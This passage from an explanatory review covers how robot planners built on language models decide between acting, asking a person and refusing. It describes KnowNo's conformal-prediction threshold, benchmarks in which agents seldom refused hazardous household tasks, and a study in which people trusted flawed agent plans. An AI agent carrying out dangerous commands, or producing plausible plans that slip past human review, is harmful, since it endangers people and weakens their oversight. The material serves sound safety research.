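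A simpler safeguard that blocks all movement until a command arrives would make the robot only as safe as the source of its commands, because even "xxx" would count as a command, as would every message from a planner. For the policies they tested, Jang and colleagues therefore conclude that the guarantee must come from outside the policy. They would like future models to output what they are about to do and whether they should start. The results for impossible instructions come from only two versions of one model, in a single simulated kitchen with no dangerous tasks.

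The commands often come from a planner, and planners also accept too many of the instructions they get. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as worded. Some were ambiguous or impossible, and others rested on a false assumption, such as a request to turn off a monitor that was already off. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39.0% of cases, and Google's robot planner Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did so in 16.5%. Changes to the prompt raised ER 1.6's rate to 93.6%, so a warning that didn't help the VLAs helps a planner a great deal. However, the right response to every instruction in the set is to hold back, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%.

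### How KnowNo chooses between acting and asking

KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, calculates when to ask instead of relying on a prompt. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

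1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads off the probability of each letter.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a threshold passes.
4. If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

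Like SayCan, KnowNo uses the language model's probabilities, but it scores the letter labeling each option instead of the whole sentence, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities regardless of meaning. In a test where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time when whole sentences were scored and 79% of the time when letters were scored.

### Deriving the threshold

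The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Each past case consists of a scene, an instruction and the step that the person really wanted. Its error score is

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

For N cases and a permitted error rate ε, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

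k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and a permitted error rate of 20%, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, **0.65**, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.93. The 16th is 0.65, so an option passes if its probability is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. With invented probabilities, two instructions might turn out like this:

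| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl into the microwave | **0.50** | **0.90** |
| Metal bowl into the microwave | **0.40** | 0.04 |
| Plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The robot asks which bowl the person means in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

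This keeps errors to 20% if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The right option is left out only if its score is larger than the 16th smallest old score, which means it takes place 17, 18, 19 or 20, a 4 in 20 chance.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities in the past cases, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the letters D and E. With KnowNo, it still produced a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases. Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67%.

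For tasks with several steps, the score depends on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task and not just each step.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 20% error rate is an average over many possible sets of past cases. With 19 cases, the true error rate for a particular set typically differs from 20% by about 9 points. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a somewhat stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99% probability for their set. Labelling 400 cases took an hour and a half for single steps and about four hours for longer tasks.

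The target is also an average over situations. A robot could be wrong about bowls half the time and still meet it, if it is right about drinks nearly every time and people seldom mention bowls. The permitted errors include cases where only a wrong option passes, and the robot then acts on it without asking.

The guarantee depends above all on new situations being statistically similar to those used for calibration. If a family calibrates the robot in its kitchen and then moves house, or a visitor words requests differently, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer applies. It also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, the arm can carry out the chosen step, and the person always answers correctly.

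### Robots that ask most of the time

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. An arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes, but had only a partial list of them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as the one about the bowl. The main alternative method adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the total reaches a set level. It asks for help if this takes more than one option. Ren and colleagues adjusted that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

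| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: never asking | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen: KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen: adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: never asking | 62% | 51% | – |

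Asking raised the share of correct plans by 35 percentage points in one test and 25 in the other, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the alternative. It still asked at least once in 92% of the 50 sorting attempts. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot might ask less often. In simulation, KnowNo asked questions in 18% to 79% of tasks, depending on the type of instruction. It asked least often when the instruction only used an unusual word for an object, and most often when the instruction left the number of objects vague.

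In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of step, so grasps can still fail.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, point out that the stricter the target, the more options pass and the more often a person has to step in. During training, whenever the right option passes, they penalise the language model in proportion to how far the strongest wrong option exceeds the threshold. The robot recalibrates after training, so the guarantee still holds. In a simulated grid world, the robot asked for help less often than it did with ordinary training.

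Other researchers have applied this decision to the robot's movements instead of its plan. Yuan and colleagues' robot asks about the predicted outcomes of its movements. Jang and colleagues list several designs from 2025 and 2026 that decide whether to act or abstain before a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot.

### Clear commands that are dangerous

A command can be dangerous without being ambiguous. If the only bowl on the counter is metal, "put the bowl in the microwave" may leave a single option above the threshold, and KnowNo would carry it out without asking for help. To prevent this, the planner would have to refuse or warn a person about the danger.

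*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested this with household tasks in a simulator. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 450 of its 750 tasks are hazardous. Of nine agents built on language models, five never refused a hazardous task, and the most cautious refused 10%. One agent carried out 69% of the hazardous tasks described in detail.

An agent may complete few hazardous tasks because it tries and fails, rather than because it is cautious. In *SafeMind* (2025), a GPT-4o agent refused 37.0% of the detailed hazardous tasks and completed 32.3%. When the commands were more abstract, it refused 13.3% and completed 36.8%. If both figures are shares of all the abstract tasks, the agent neither refused nor completed about half of them, and a more capable robot might complete those too.

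Recognising a hazard doesn't always lead to a refusal either. The 2026 review describes another test, AGENTSAFE, in which even models that perceived the scene well almost never refused. In a third test, IS-Bench, reasoning about safety in written text made agents safer, but they finished fewer tasks.

Most of these results come from models that are now old, but a recent planner isn't necessarily cautious. Google DeepMind's ER 2 follows safety instructions far better than ER 1.6, which is only three months older.

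### Whether people notice a bad plan

If the planner misses a problem, a person reading the plan might still catch it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a software agent based on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. One group only watched, one could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action, and one could do both. The trust column in this table comes from the group that only watched, and the other columns show how often the result was correct.

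| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Only watched | Edited plan | Checked actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
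| Plan a trip | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the good ones. He et al. attribute this to the plans being plausible, since all were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. They had expected editing a plan to make people more critical of it, but it didn't.

Some of that trust was reasonable. The flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time, yet the study counts everyone who trusted it as mistaken. The currency task is stronger evidence, because its plan never worked unless somebody changed it. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Both transactions were in the text, so the plan looked complete to anyone who didn't consider how the agent would carry it out. A robot's plan can mislead a reader in the same way if the arm doesn't do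 what the text says.

Editing made good plans worse. Experts' ratings of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and the agent then set the alarms correctly less often. Checking individual actions worked better on the trip, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even so, more than three quarters of the people who could check its actions got a wrong result. Taking part in both stages was more tiring. People more experienced with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was right.

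The participants were online workers who earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result and risked none of their own money. Someone standing next to a robot with a full kettle would probably pay more attention, and could also watch the arm, as the people who corrected the traces of Zawalski and colleagues' robot did.

Answering KnowNo's question is easier than reviewing a whole plan. A person choosing between two bowls usually knows which one they meant, while a reviewer has to find the mistake in a page of sensible-looking steps. But Ren and colleagues assumed that people answer correctly and didn't measure how often they do. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of tasks, so if people answered one question in ten wrongly, its share of correct plans could fall from 87% to as low as 80%, below its 85% target. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration,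 which would require past cases that record the answers people gave as well as the right ones.
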